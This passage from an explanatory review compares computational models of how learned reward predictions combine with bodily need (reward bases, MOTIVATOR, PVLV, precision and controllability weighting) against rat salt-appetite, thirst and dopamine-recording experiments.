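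The weights also reflect only present need. An animal that has just eaten has a food weight of about 0, so the model gives almost no value to food it will need tomorrow. Keramati and Gutkin make a related objection to incentive salience. The animals that learned to warm up before an ethanol injection had a normal temperature when the cue came on, so there was no temperature deficit for κ to amplify. The same objection applies to a warmth weight in the reward bases model.

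To test their idea in the brain, Millidge and colleagues reanalyzed recordings from dopamine neurons in a monkey that saw pictures predicting different amounts of juice or banana. If every neuron carried the same overall error, neurons that responded strongly to the picture for the most juice should also have responded strongly to the picture for the most banana. The correlation between the two responses was close to zero. In 7 of 19 neurons, the effect of value depended significantly on the type of reward, compared with about one expected by chance. Most neurons responded to a mixture of both types, so the brain doesn't seem to have a separate set of dopamine neurons for each. Millidge and colleagues note that 19 neurons from one monkey are a small sample, and they know of no other published recordings that could test the prediction.

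Fruit flies fit the simplest version better. Different dopamine neurons in a fly respond to sugar, water, courtship and unpleasant events, and mostly connect to output neurons in their own compartment. Flies have no cortex, which supports the argument that an animal can adjust values to its needs without elaborate planning.

### A circuit where need meets the cue

Seventeen years before the reward bases model, *Neural Dynamics Underlying Impaired Autonomic and Conditioned Responses* (Grossberg, Bullock and Dranias, 2007) presented MOTIVATOR, a simulated circuit that changes the value of cues without new learning. Its lateral hypothalamus receives signals about taste and about the body's levels of sugar, salt, fat and amino acids. The amygdala links cues to this information and calculates what the predicted food is worth now. The orbitofrontal cortex then assigns that worth to the cue, so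 that the animal looks at and approaches the more valuable of the available cues.

The researchers used the circuit to simulate what they call the dessert effect, in which someone who is full of turkey still eats ice cream. They reduced the signals for one food's nutrients and made its tastes less effective. The cue for that food lost value while cues for other foods kept theirs, with no further pairing of cue and food.

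MOTIVATOR and the reward bases model adjust learned value to bodily need in different parts of the brain. The reward bases model does this in the striatum, where slow changes in dopamine would set the weights and rapid bursts would carry the prediction errors. MOTIVATOR relies on the amygdala, so it makes predictions about brain damage that the reward bases model doesn't. Removing the amygdala from MOTIVATOR, for instance, leaves basic learning about cues intact but removes the circuit's means of adjusting a cue to the present value of its food.

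### Recordings while needs change

The most direct recordings come from Tindell, Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience*. They taught rats that one tone came before a squirt of sugar solution, another before salt solution three times as strong as seawater, and a third before nothing. Neurons in the ventral pallidum fired strongly only to the sugar tone. The researchers then used injections to give the rats, overnight, a need for salt that they had never had before. They played the tones without the solutions, so the rats couldn't learn from tasting the salt that it had become pleasant. The neurons now fired at least as much to the salt tone as to the sugar tone, while their responses to the other two tones didn't increase.

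A change in the cue's stored value can't explain this, because the rats had no new experience to learn from. But the recordings don't show whether wanting went from negative to positive or from zero to a high level. A neuron's firing rate can't fall below zero, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so the same response would be consistent with either change.

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, review a later experiment that used Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active neurons. The need for salt alone produced no significant increase in Fos in the ventral tegmental area, which contains many dopamine neurons, but need together with a cue for salt produced a clear increase. In the nucleus accumbens, need alone had at most a third of the effect of need and cue together. Dayan and Berridge take such results as evidence that the brain uses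 a model of what the cue predicts, whereas Millidge and colleagues think separate critics could be enough.

Recordings of dopamine release suggest that bodily need does not always change the response to a learned cue at once. *Physiological state gates acquisition and expression of mesolimbic reward prediction signals* (Cone, Fortin and colleagues, 2016) reports measurements from rats' nucleus accumbens. When the rats ran short of sodium, the dopamine response to the taste of salt changed without any prior experience of salt in that state. The response to a cue for salt developed only after extensive experience of salt as something good, and from then on it appeared when the rats needed salt. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) also reports that sodium deficiency alters dopamine neurons' responses to tasting salt.

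This is a problem for the reward bases model. Millidge and colleagues multiply each TD error by the current need, so a cue for salt should produce a dopamine response the first time the animal hears it while short of salt. It is less of a problem for the idea that need changes value, because the ventral pallidum did respond on early presentations. That signal may come from somewhere other than dopamine.

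When both outcomes have always been good, dopamine does follow need quickly. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016) let rats fill up on either food or sugar solution and then choose between them. Dopamine release fell for whichever they had just had, and it also rose for sugar after they filled up on food. The old pattern returned when the researchers tested the rats hungry again. According to Millidge and colleagues, who reanalyzed the results, the difference was there on the first trial, before the rats had received any of the reward they were tired of. Their model reproduces this, although they chose its weights to fit the data.

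*Need selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses* lists several studies in which hunger increased dopamine release to cues for food, and others in which thirst did the same for water. Need seems able to raise or lower a learned dopamine response immediately, but a cue that has only predicted something unpleasant may have no such response to raise.

Need can also affect how much an animal learns. In one study that Millidge and colleagues describe, rats trained while hungry later had a dopamine response to the cue for food, whereas rats trained while full responded only to the food, as if they had never learned about the cue. Multiplying the prediction error by need explains this difference. The resulting learning rule multiplies by the weight twice, so an animal with a food weight of 0.1 learns about food at a hundredth of the usual speed. A drawback of the rule is that an animal in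 perfect salt balance would learn nothing about where salt is.

### Different predictions from the switch

Byrnes's scorecard includes a learned prediction of tasting salt, which works much like the salt critic in the reward bases model. In both models, a cue for nasty salt can therefore attract a rat that suddenly needs salt, and the recordings from the ventral pallidum fit either model. The models differ on distant rewards, preparation for future needs, and what remains after a need has passed.

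In the reward bases model, a change in need changes the value of every cue that predicts salt, however far ahead, and only discounting reduces the effect. Byrnes expects a visceral prediction to affect a rodent's decisions only when the event is seconds away. The κ model also leaves the values of distant cues unchanged, because it changes only the immediate reward. Grossberg and colleagues cite experiments that favor these narrower predictions. The value of a cue that had come before food changed automatically with the animal's need, but the value of a higher-order cue, which had come before another cue, changed only after the animal experienced the food again in the new state.

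Learning to warm up before an ethanol injection also fits the switch. The drop in temperature would trigger an innate command to produce heat, and the predictor would learn to give that command as soon as the cue appeared. Homeostatic reinforcement learning explains the behavior differently: warming up early is rewarding because it reduces the disturbance that follows. Models that multiply learned value by present need don't explain it without some addition.

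The switch model and the reward bases model should differ most clearly after a need has passed. In the switch model, an override also trains the valence guess. Suppose a rat has a valence guess of −5 for the salt tone, and while short of salt it hears the tone ten times without getting any. If each tone triggers an override of +5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the valence guess rises to about +1.5. In the reward bases model, the ten tones without salt would shrink both predictions to about a third, and once the salt weight returned to −1, the tone would be worth about −0.3. To test this, an experimenter would have to find and record the valence guess itself, because innate circuits that detect plenty of salt might override the guess again and make the rat avoid the tone under both models.

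## Models that gate or weight signals by relevance and reliability

In the need-based models, the body's state changes a cue's value. Other models use more general rules to combine learned predictions with innate signals. Some count a signal only when it is relevant, such as when food has just reached the mouth. Others weight each signal by how reliable it has been.

### One system for rewards and one for cues

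PVLV, pronounced "Pavlov", stands for primary value and learned value. *PVLV* (O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues, 2007) proposed the model as a more biological alternative to TD learning. *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine* (Mollick, Hazy and colleagues, 2020) added punishment and many more brain areas.

The model splits the critic into two learners. The primary value system learns how much reward to expect when a reward is due, and the learned value system learns what a cue is worth. The primary value system controls the dopamine signal during rewards, and the learned value system controls it when a cue appears. In simplified form, with PV and LV for the two predictions:

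- when a reward arrives or is due, dopamine = r − PV
- at other times, dopamine = the rise in LV

The first rule must cover expected rewards that don't come, because dopamine neurons pause at those moments. The primary value system learns by moving its prediction, PV, a fraction of the way towards the actual reward, r. The learned value system also learns when a reward arrives, by linking that reward to any cue still active in memory.

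Suppose a light comes on ten seconds before a drop of juice. A one-step TD learner with steps of 0.3 seconds would need more than 30 trials before the light gained any value. PVLV gives the light some value after one trial if the brain remembers it until the juice arrives. Mollick and colleagues assign this memory to the orbitofrontal cortex. Byrnes relies on lasting thoughts for the same purpose.

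In the model, the amygdala holds the learned value and excites dopamine neurons when a cue appears. The ventral striatum holds the primary value and blocks the dopamine response to an expected reward. If the reward fails to come, the ventral striatum pauses dopamine firing through the lateral habenula, a small structure that can silence dopamine neurons.

### What PVLV explains and what it leaves out

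With a cue one step before a reward of 1 and no discounting, the TD errors at the cue and the reward always add up to 1. If the cue's value has reached 0.3, the burst at the cue is 0.3 and the burst at the reward is 0.7. Mollick and colleagues cite recordings that don't fit this pattern. When more than about four seconds separated the cue from the reward, the cue came to produce a substantial burst, but the burst at the reward hardly shrank, even after very long training. Two separate learners can produce this result. A TD learner with an imprecise clock might also produce it, because it could not predict exactly when the reward was due.

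Simple TD learning also has trouble with cues that signal the absence of reward. Suppose an animal has learned that a light brings juice, and then repeatedly gets the light together with a tone and no juice. The tone comes to produce a pause in dopamine firing even when played alone, so a TD critic would give it a value of about −1. But when the tone is played alone and nothing bad follows, the error at the usual time of the juice should be 0 − (−1) = +1, which would appear as a burst of dopamine firing. Tobler, Dickinson and Schultz looked for this burst in 2003 and didn't find it.

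PVLV handles such findings by storing evidence for a reward and evidence against it in separate pathways. When the tone comes alone, there is no expectation of juice for the evidence against it to cancel. This separation also explains why animals seem to keep a prediction after it stops coming true. If a light no longer brings food, an animal stops responding to it, but a single unexpected meal can restore most of the response. In PVLV, the animal has learned an exception without erasing the original prediction. A learned value can therefore combine two opposing learned predictions before any innate signal is involved.

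Mollick and colleagues designed the model with these findings in mind, so reproducing them is weaker evidence than predicting something new. They also don't simulate how the orbitofrontal cortex maintains its expectation of a reward. They say it clears that expectation once the reward has come, and use this to explain why an early reward causes a burst but no pause at the usual time.

*Timing and expectation of reward*, which presents a rival model, criticizes the earlier versions of PVLV for not explaining how the signal that controls the cancellation of the burst adjusts to different delays. Because that signal rises from the cue until the reward, the paper adds, an early reward would cause a weakened burst. This point may favor PVLV, because Mollick and colleagues cite recordings in which bursts were larger the earlier the reward came.

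### How the gate differs from Byrnes's switch

PVLV's gate selects a dopamine signal, while Byrnes's switch selects a value that also controls behavior. The fairest comparison is therefore between PVLV's dopamine signal and the error in Byrnes's circuit. Suppose an animal has fully learned that a cue brings a reward worth 5, and its predictions stay at 5 while it waits:

| Moment | PVLV dopamine | Error in Byrnes's circuit | Actual valence in Byrnes's circuit |
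|---|---|---|---|
| The cue appears | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| The animal waits | 0 | 0 | +5 |
| The reward arrives | 0 | 0 | +5 |

The first two columns are identical, so this experiment couldn't distinguish between the models. Their predictions differ when the delay is long. Byrnes's circuit has one predictor, and if its output is still 5 just before the reward, the reward can't produce an error. In PVLV, the reward can still produce an error after the cue is fully learned, as in the recordings with long delays. Byrnes's circuit could explain those recordings if the valence guess dropped during the wait, but the drop would also produce an error.

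The models also differ on whether a prediction can train itself, as it can in the defer-to-predictor mode of Byrnes's model. Early versions of PVLV relied on rewards to train the learned value system, partly because a burst caused by a cue might otherwise strengthen the response to that same cue without limit. In the 2020 version, cue-driven bursts contribute to learning, but a cue must come at least 50 to 100 milliseconds before the event that trains it, so a burst can raise the value of an earlier cue but not of the cue that caused it. Byrnes's 0.3-second delay has a similar effect, because the predictor learns only from what comes after its output.

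### The published model closest to Byrnes's

In a footnote added in June 2026, Byrnes wrote that a model published in 2024 by Lee and colleagues, including Nathaniel Daw, is probably the closest match in the literature to his own view of the valence guess circuit, though not a perfect one. This circuit loops from the cortex through the striatum and back.

Lee and colleagues argue that each dopamine neuron signals the prediction error for one feature of the situation. This would explain why neurons in the same part of the midbrain respond to different things while an animal moves through a complex environment, yet respond more alike when it gets a reward. Suppose a critic predicts value by adding contributions from two features, the sight of a doorway and the animal's speed. In one step, the doorway's contribution rises from 2 to 4 while the speed's contribution stays at 3. With no reward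 and no discounting, the total error is 2. A neuron for the doorway would signal +2, and a neuron for speed would signal 0. A reward would affect both neurons, so they would respond to it in a similar way.

To test this, Lee and colleagues trained a neural network on a navigation and decision task and compared its errors with recordings from animals doing the same task. The network reproduced the main differences between neurons. The researchers think models with several complete copies of the classic circuit explain these differences poorly. The reward bases model, which has separate critics for food, water and salt, is a model of this general kind.

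Lee and colleagues agree with Byrnes mostly about wiring. In both accounts, dopamine neurons can send different training signals to different parts of the striatum, depending on what those parts respond to. However, Lee and colleagues keep the textbook sum and include no innate circuit that overrides the total. Their features, such as a doorway, contribute to a single overall value, whereas each of Byrnes's visceral predictions has its own correct answer. A prediction of goosebumps, for example, can be right when the valence guess is wrong.

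Some evidence from mice fits the feature-specific account. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports visual responses in dopamine neurons that supply the dorsomedial striatum. That region receives input from the visual cortex and responds to sights before any training, so it could pass a visual feature to the dopamine neurons. But the responses might instead come from the superior colliculus, which is mostly innate. They would then be evidence of the Steering Subsystem's activity, and little evidence of how the critic is divided.

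### Weighting by precision

A gate has to pick one signal even when both are informative. The alternative is to weight each signal by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance (the average squared size of its errors). Suppose the learned prediction for a berry is +4 with a variance of 4, and the innate reading of its bitter taste is −2 with a variance of 1. Their precisions are 0.25 and 1, so the combined estimate is

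(0.25 × 4 + 1 × (−2)) / (0.25 + 1) = −0.8

The animal should spit the berry out, even though a plain average of the two signals would be +1. Weighting the signals by precision gives the same result as Byrnes's weighted average with a w of 0.8 for the innate value. Byrnes leaves open how the brain sets w, and precision is one possible answer. If the two signals' errors are independent, weighting by precision gives the weighted average with the smallest variance.

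The formula assumes that both numbers estimate the same thing, which isn't always true. A dental patient who took a precision-weighted average of present pain and future benefit would leave, because the pain is much more certain. The textbook sum is the right way to combine rewards from different times. Precision weighting suits cases like the berry, where the learned prediction and the taste both indicate whether it's good to eat.

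In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan applied this kind of reasoning to a related conflict, between a system that plans ahead and one that relies on stored values. In their account, each system tracks its own uncertainty, and the more certain one controls behavior. Neither system is innate, but later researchers used the same idea to explain when innate responses take control.

### Innate approach against learned actions

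Animals tend to approach cues for reward and to avoid or freeze at cues for punishment, regardless of what those responses achieve. Psychologists call this Pavlovian control. The animal learns what the cue predicts, but its response to the prediction is innate. In instrumental control, the animal learns what each action leads to. The two can conflict, as in an experiment by Wayne Hershberger in which newborn chicks had to walk away from a cup of food to get it, because the cup moved away when they approached. The chicks struggled to learn this and kept walking towards the cup.

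Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, propose that the brain gives more weight to whichever system predicts reward better. The Pavlovian predictor keeps one estimate per cue, and the instrumental predictor keeps one for each action with each cue. If actions make a difference, the instrumental predictor does better. If they don't, its extra estimates mostly fit noise, because each of them rests on fewer trials. Their rule for combining the two is

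V = w × V(Pavlovian) + (1 − w) × V(instrumental)

The weight w is the probability that rewards are uncontrollable, given everything the person has seen. The model works it out from a running score L:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

After a reward, L changes by log(c/a), where c is the chance of reward predicted from the cue alone and a is the chance predicted from the cue and the action. If no reward comes, L changes by log((1 − c)/(1 − a)).

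Suppose a person sees a cue for which pressing a key brings a reward 25% of the time and not pressing brings one 75% of the time. They have pressed on half the trials, so c is 0.5. L starts at 0.5, the value that Dorfman and Gershman used, which makes w about 0.62. The Pavlovian system gives pressing a value of 0.5, because expecting a reward encourages action, and gives not pressing a value of 0. The combined values are

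- pressing: 0.62 × 0.5 + 0.38 × 0.25 ≈ 0.41
- not pressing: 0.38 × 0.75 ≈ 0.28

The person will usually press, which is a mistake. If they don't press once and get a reward, L falls by about 0.41 and w drops to 0.52. After a second such trial, w drops to 0.42 and not pressing has the higher value.

Dorfman and Gershman tested the idea in two online experiments. People learned when to press a key in response to colored shapes and earned a little money for each reward. For one shape, pressing earned a reward 75% of the time, and for another, not pressing did. A third shape set the level of control. In the low-control condition, it paid out half the time whatever the person did, and in the high-control condition, pressing paid out 80% of the time. They measured Pavlovian control by how much more accurate people were when they had to press than when they had to hold back.

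| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 271 | 183 |
| People analyzed | 185 | 129 |
| Trials per person | 120 | 240 |
| Comparison | Between people | Within each person |
| Size of the effect (Cohen's d) | 0.31 | 0.18 |

In both experiments, the bias towards pressing was stronger when people had less control. Both effects were small and only just reached statistical significance. A model with a changing weight fitted people's choices much better than one with a fixed weight, and the bias faded with practice, as the changing-weight model predicts.

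Dorfman and Gershman excluded about 30% of participants from the main analysis for poor accuracy, including anyone who was right less than 30% of the time in any condition. That rule could have removed the people with the strongest bias, who press when they should hold back. Dorfman and Gershman also acknowledge a competing explanation from Swart and colleagues, who found that people learn faster from rewarded actions than from rewarded inaction. This difference would raise the instrumental system's own estimate of the value of pressing.

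Later evidence is mixed. Gershman, Guitart-Masip and Cavanagh (2021), in *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, found that a slow rhythm in people's frontal cortex tracked the level of control that the model inferred. In *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation above the Medial Prefrontal Cortex Facilitates Decision-Making*, participants who received sham stimulation showed about the same Pavlovian bias with high and low control on the preregistered measure. A difference in the expected direction appeared only in a parameter of the fitted model. The researchers argue that this parameter is more sensitive because it accounts for learning. They may be right, but the evidence then depends on having the right model.

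*Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour* presents a simpler rule, in which Pavlovian control weakens when one action is clearly better than the others. In one simulation, an animal avoids a shock 20% of the time after a red cue, whatever it does. After a black cue, it avoids the shock 20% of the time if it pulls a chain and never otherwise. Its best chance of avoiding the shock is the same in both cases, but the simulated animal relies more on planning after the black cue.

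### A fear system that fades as surprises shrink

Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, use a similar weight for safety. An ordinary reinforcement learner adds rewards and punishments together, so later gains can make up for early injuries. A real animal may not survive long enough to collect the gains. Mahajan and colleagues therefore add a separate fear system that learns only from punishment and favors withdrawal:

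- withdrawing: (1 − ω) × Q + ω × expected pain
- any other action: (1 − ω) × Q

Q is the ordinary learned value of the action, including reward and punishment, and ω is the weight of fear. Suppose going forward has a Q of 0.6, withdrawing has a Q of 0.3, and the expected pain is 0.2. With an ω of 0.5, the combined values are 0.30 for going forward and 0.25 for withdrawing. With an ω of 0.7, they are 0.18 and 0.23, so the agent withdraws.

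The weight, ω, depends on surprise. The agent keeps a running average of its absolute TD errors and multiplies it by a constant κ to get ω, which is capped at 1. In the main simulation, κ is 6.5, so an average error of 0.1 gives an ω of 0.65. As the agent learns its environment, its errors shrink and fear has less influence.

In that simulation, an agent crossed a grid to reach a goal worth +1, and some squares inflicted 0.1 of pain. Each agent had 1,000 attempts. A fixed ω of 0.5 reduced the total pain but made the agent slower. An agent with a fixed ω of 0.9 did badly on both pain and speed, because it was so cautious that it had trouble finding the goal. The flexible agent was almost as safe as the one with an ω of 0.5 and much faster. Its ω settled at about 0.42 and didn't fall further because one move in ten randomly went the wrong way, which kept producing errors.

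Several choices helped the flexible agent. Mahajan and colleagues tuned its settings for each environment but compared it with only three fixed weights in the main test, so a well-chosen fixed weight might have done nearly as well. They describe their claim as modest, saying only that some settings ease the conflict between safety and speed. They also trained the "innate" withdrawal responses beforehand in the same grid, using only punishments, whereas animals inherit general defenses rather than knowledge of the particular place they are about to explore. And the average error started at zero, so the agent gave the withdrawal responses no weight until something surprised it. An animal that might not survive its first surprise would need to start with a high ω.

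They then tested 28 people in virtual reality. On each of 240 trials, a jellyfish appeared in one of four colors, and the person either touched it or pulled their hand back. The wrong choice usually brought a painful electric shock. In the first half of the experiment, two of the colors carried a 50% chance of a shock whatever the person did. In the second half, the right choice for those colors avoided the shock 80% of the time. People received about 89 shocks on average, compared with 120 expected by chance.

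Direct measures of choices and reaction times showed no significant effect of fear. The support comes from a comparison of four fitted models, in which the one with a flexible ω did best. Adding a constant tendency to touch the jellyfish produced most of the improvement, and letting ω vary produced the next largest share. Control only increased during the experiment, so a fear that wore off with time might fit equally well, but none of the four models included one. Mahajan and colleagues say a stricter test would also make some outcomes less certain in the second half.

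### Control is different from predictability

Dorfman and Gershman's weight compares two predictors, while Mahajan and colleagues' weight, ω, tracks the size of one learner's prediction errors. Both weights should rise when outcomes are random, but they differ when a shock always follows a cue, whatever the animal does. The animal soon expects the shock, so the errors disappear and ω falls to zero. Under Dorfman and Gershman's rule, the simpler Pavlovian predictor keeps its advantage because the action makes no difference.

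The reverse happens when the animal has control but the outcomes are noisy. In the jellyfish task, a person who always chooses correctly is still shocked on 20% of trials. If a shock counts as −1, their average error is 0.32, compared with 0.5 for a jellyfish they can't control. The weight of fear therefore falls by only about a third, however much they practice. Under Dorfman and Gershman's rule, enough evidence of control would bring the Pavlovian weight close to zero. Mahajan and colleagues cite work by Ligneul and colleagues suggesting that control matters more than predictability, which would favor the comparison of predictors. But Mahajan and colleagues' own measure is easy to compute in large environments and steadier from trial to trial.

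### When the estimate of reliability is wrong

All these rules need an estimate of reliability, and an agent can get that wrong too. In the berry example, the animal correctly gave its learned prediction of +4 a variance of 4. If it wrongly gave the prediction a variance of 0.25, the combined estimate would be

(4 × 4 + 1 × (−2)) / (4 + 1) = 2.8

The animal would swallow the berry. Its prediction is no better than before, but its false confidence now outweighs an accurate taste.

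Such confidence can build up through ordinary learning. In Dorfman and Gershman's model, suppose that when the cue rewards holding back, a person still presses on half the trials. L falls by an average of about 0.13 per trial. After 100 trials it is near −12.6, and the Pavlovian weight is only a few parts in a million. If rewards then become completely random, L rises by about 0.14 per trial at first, so the weight needs at least 88 trials to return to a half. It would take longer than that because the instrumental estimates move towards 0.5 in the meantime and the evidence for either predictor weakens.

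The agent's own behavior also affects the evidence it gets. A person who always holds back correctly would learn nothing more about control from that cue, because the cue alone would predict the reward as well as the cue and the action together. Avoidance is worse, since it can prevent a mistaken fear from ever being tested. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that this happens in some chronic pain, when people avoid a movement that used to hurt and so never find out that it has become safe. They think treatment should help these patients recognize what they can control, so that fear gives way when it should.

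The salty tone is an especially hard case for reliability weighting. An animal that has heard the tone before hundreds of unpleasant mouthfuls has good reason to trust its prediction of −5. Suppose the prediction has a variance of 0.1. Even if an innate circuit could use the animal's new need for salt to produce an estimate of +5 with a variance of 1, the combined value would be

(10 × (−5) + 1 × 5) / (10 + 1) ≈ −4.1

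The animal would still avoid the tone, because its record of accurate predictions comes from a time when its body had enough salt. It could trust old predictions less whenever its bodily state changed, but doing this for every prediction would also discard what it knows about predators and shelter. To lower its confidence only in the predictions that the change affects, it would still need to know that the tone predicts salt.

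## What the salt and thirst experiments in rats show

Rats can suddenly want salt even if they have only ever found it disgusting. But thirsty rats often fail to work for a drink that would relieve their thirst if they have never had that drink while thirsty. An account of how learned predictions and innate signals combine has to explain both results.

### The Dead Sea salt experiment

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested 12 female rats, each with a thin tube implanted in its mouth. During training, a metal lever came out of the wall as a sound played, and the tube then delivered a 9% salt solution, three times as salty as seawater, whether or not the rat touched the lever. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, came before a sugar solution, and a third lever predicted nothing.

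Byrnes, citing the experiment's supplementary methods, says that the salt lever stayed out for eight seconds and went back in just as the salt arrived. He adds that the rats had been well nourished all their lives and had never run short of salt.

After at least 50 pairings of lever and solution, the rats turned away from the salt lever whenever it appeared, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it. The researchers then injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together mimic the brain's signals of severe salt deficiency. The next day the rats saw the levers again, at first without any solution.

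The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it and within seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. One rat went to the slot in the wall before the lever had even come out. The researchers scored each presentation by counting approaches, sniffs and nibbles and subtracting signs of avoidance. The salt lever's score went from negative to strongly positive, while the sugar lever's hardly changed. The rats ignored the third lever throughout, so the injections hadn't just made them want to nibble any lever.

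In the second half of the test, the salt solution followed the lever again. Signs of pleasure at the taste, such as sticking out the tongue, were 40 times as common as on any earlier day, and signs of disgust fell by more than half. But the rats showed no more interest in the lever than they had before tasting the salt. That night they drank about 21 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with less than 3 ml normally.

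Twelve rats is a small group, but the change was large and nearly all of them showed it. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that training with the sugar lever might have made it easier for the rats to find a lever attractive. The experiment also had no lever for a different unpleasant taste, such as something bitter, so the controls don't quite rule out that a need for salt makes rats approach cues for unpleasant tastes in general.

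The researchers tested the rats again several days later, when their bodies had enough salt. The salt lever no longer attracted them, although they hadn't tasted the 9% solution since the earlier test. This result could have shown whether the period of need left a lasting trace in the lever's learned value, as Byrnes's switch model predicts. But the article describes the return to avoidance as partial in one place and as roughly complete in another. The rats had also tasted the salt as pleasant during the period of need, which could have left a trace under other models too.

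### Why a stored value fails

Suppose each mouthful of salt gives a reward of −5 and the learning rate is 0.1. After 50 pairings, the lever's stored value is about −4.97, and it is unchanged when the lever first appears in the new bodily state. Each presentation without salt then moves the value a tenth of the way toward 0, so after ten presentations it is about −1.7. More presentations would bring it closer to 0 but never above it, because no positive reward has ever followed the lever.

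Dayan and Berridge call a value of this kind model-free. It records how good or bad things turned out, but not what happened. A TD error calculated in one bodily state can't be used to work out how the value should change in another, and it can't explain why the rats changed their behavior only toward the salt lever.

A model-based agent predicts what will happen next and then evaluates it. Predicting the salt is not enough, because the rat would still have to evaluate intense saltiness, and all its memories of it were bad. A planner such as MuZero, which learns to predict rewards from the rewards it has received, would avoid the lever too.

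Byrnes draws this distinction in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, an early account that he has since marked as deprecated. A reader objected that many planning algorithms can calculate the true reward for any situation they imagine, and that such an agent would go to the lever at once. Byrnes agreed but thought it unrealistic that a brain could do this, because an animal's reward depends on thousands of pain receptors, on hormones and on circuits with millions of neurons. To pass the salt test, however, the brain only needs to combine a prediction of salt with a signal that the body is short of it.

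### Thirsty rats and sugar water

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that rats can lack this kind of flexibility. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. Then they made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. A thirsty rat should prefer the lever, but these rats used both about equally.

Other rats had an extra stage before training, in which they occasionally received sugar water and pellets in a cage with no lever or chain. The rats that were hungry during this stage later behaved like the first group. The rest were thirsty, and in the final test they pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. They had learned what sugar water was worth to a thirsty rat before they knew how to get it. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning.

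The same thing happens when a need gets weaker. In another experiment, rats learned to work for a drink while very thirsty. When they were later less thirsty, they worked less for the drink only if they had already tried it when they weren't thirsty.

Shipley and Colwill failed to reproduce the main result in 1996. Their thirsty rats favored the action that had brought sugar water, even without special experience. Dickinson and Balleine noticed that Shipley and Colwill had used weaker sugar water, and they got the same result as Shipley and Colwill when they tried a weaker solution. Their explanation is that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which the rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives. If so, the rats had completed their incentive learning long before the experiment began.

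### Levers, flaps and doors

To get at the food or drink in these experiments, a rat had to press the lever, walk to a food tray and push open a flap. Balleine noticed in 1992 that the two actions responded differently to a change in hunger. These were the results for rats with no experience of the food in the new state:

| Hunger in training | Hunger in the test | Lever pressing | Flap opening |
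|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Full | Frequent | Rare |
| Full | Hungry | Slow | Frequent |

Lever pressing depended on how hungry the rats had been during training, while flap opening depended on how hungry they were when tested. Full rats kept pressing the lever for food and then didn't collect it. The smell of food near the flap could have contributed to this difference. But in 1995 Balleine, Dickinson and colleagues studied it more systematically and found that incentive learning had a slight effect on actions just before the rats got the food and a larger effect on earlier ones.

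An older experiment seems at first to show that lever pressing doesn't need incentive learning. For *Irrelevant Incentive Learning during Instrumental Conditioning* (1983), Dickinson and Nicholas trained thirsty rats to press a lever for a solution that either contained sodium or didn't. They then made the rats need salt and stopped delivering the solution. Rats trained with sodium pressed faster than rats trained without it. Making the rats hungry or thirsty instead had no such effect.

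But further experiments in the series showed that the rats weren't pressing the lever to get salt. In Byrnes's simplified description, the cage had one door to salt water and another to plain water. For some rats, pressing the lever opened the salt-water door, and the plain-water door opened by itself from time to time. For the rest, it was the other way around. The two doors opened equally often overall.

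When the rats later needed salt, those whose pressing had only ever brought plain water pressed as much as those whose pressing had brought salt water. Both groups pressed more than they would have without the need, and even more if they had tasted the salt water many times. The need had made the rats more active without directing them toward the action that led to salt.

A need for salt didn't make rats choose the right lever either, so the difference between the salt and thirst results probably depends at least partly on the kind of behavior. Rats readily change how they respond to a cue for salt, but not which action they choose to obtain it. They may also have an innate response to salt deficiency that they lack for thirst, but that alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

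### Predicting the taste itself

Dayan and Berridge infer that the salt lever made the rats expect saltiness, and that the rats' brains then computed the value of saltiness given the body's lack of salt. They call this model-based Pavlovian prediction.

Other experiments suggest that animals learn which outcome a cue predicts. Animals normally don't learn about a second cue if the first already predicts the reward, an effect called blocking. But they do learn about the second cue if the reward changes to a different one of equal value when that cue is introduced. A critic that stored only value would have no prediction error to learn from, because the value stays the same.

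The prediction may be quite simple. Dayan and Berridge revive Pavlov's idea that a cue partly activates the same sensory areas of the brain as the outcome. Pigeons, for instance, peck a key differently depending on whether it predicts food or water. In a 1982 experiment, Wirsig and Grill found that rats without a neocortex could still use what they had learned about salt the first time they needed it, so this process doesn't require elaborate planning in the cortex.

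Dayan and Berridge explain the thirsty rats' behavior with Daw, Niv and Dayan's idea that the more certain of two systems, planning or habit, takes control. Suppose the planning system values sugar water at 6 and pellets at 2, but with a variance of 9 because the rat has never had sugar water while thirsty. The habit system values the lever and the chain at 4 each, with a variance of 1. It is more certain, so it takes control and the rat treats the two alike. Drinking sugar water while thirsty might reduce the planning system's variance to 0.5, and the rat would then favor the lever.

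On this account, the rats already have a good estimate of what the drink is worth but don't act on it. But the salt-starved rats had even more reason to be uncertain, since their bodily state was new and all their experience of the salt solution had been bad. Dayan and Berridge suggest that Pavlovian predictions might be less uncertain because they don't depend on whether an action works. That is possible, but Dayan and Berridge give no independent measure of the uncertainty.

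Experiments with dopamine-blocking drugs provide some evidence for two separate mechanisms. The drugs weaken the pull of a reward cue, but rats given them can still learn what a food or drink is worth in a new bodily state. Dayan and Berridge consider the question open and say that nobody had yet proposed a complete algorithm for turning a predicted taste into a new value. Byrnes's circuit and the reward bases model, both published later, are candidates.

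### Byrnes's two pathways

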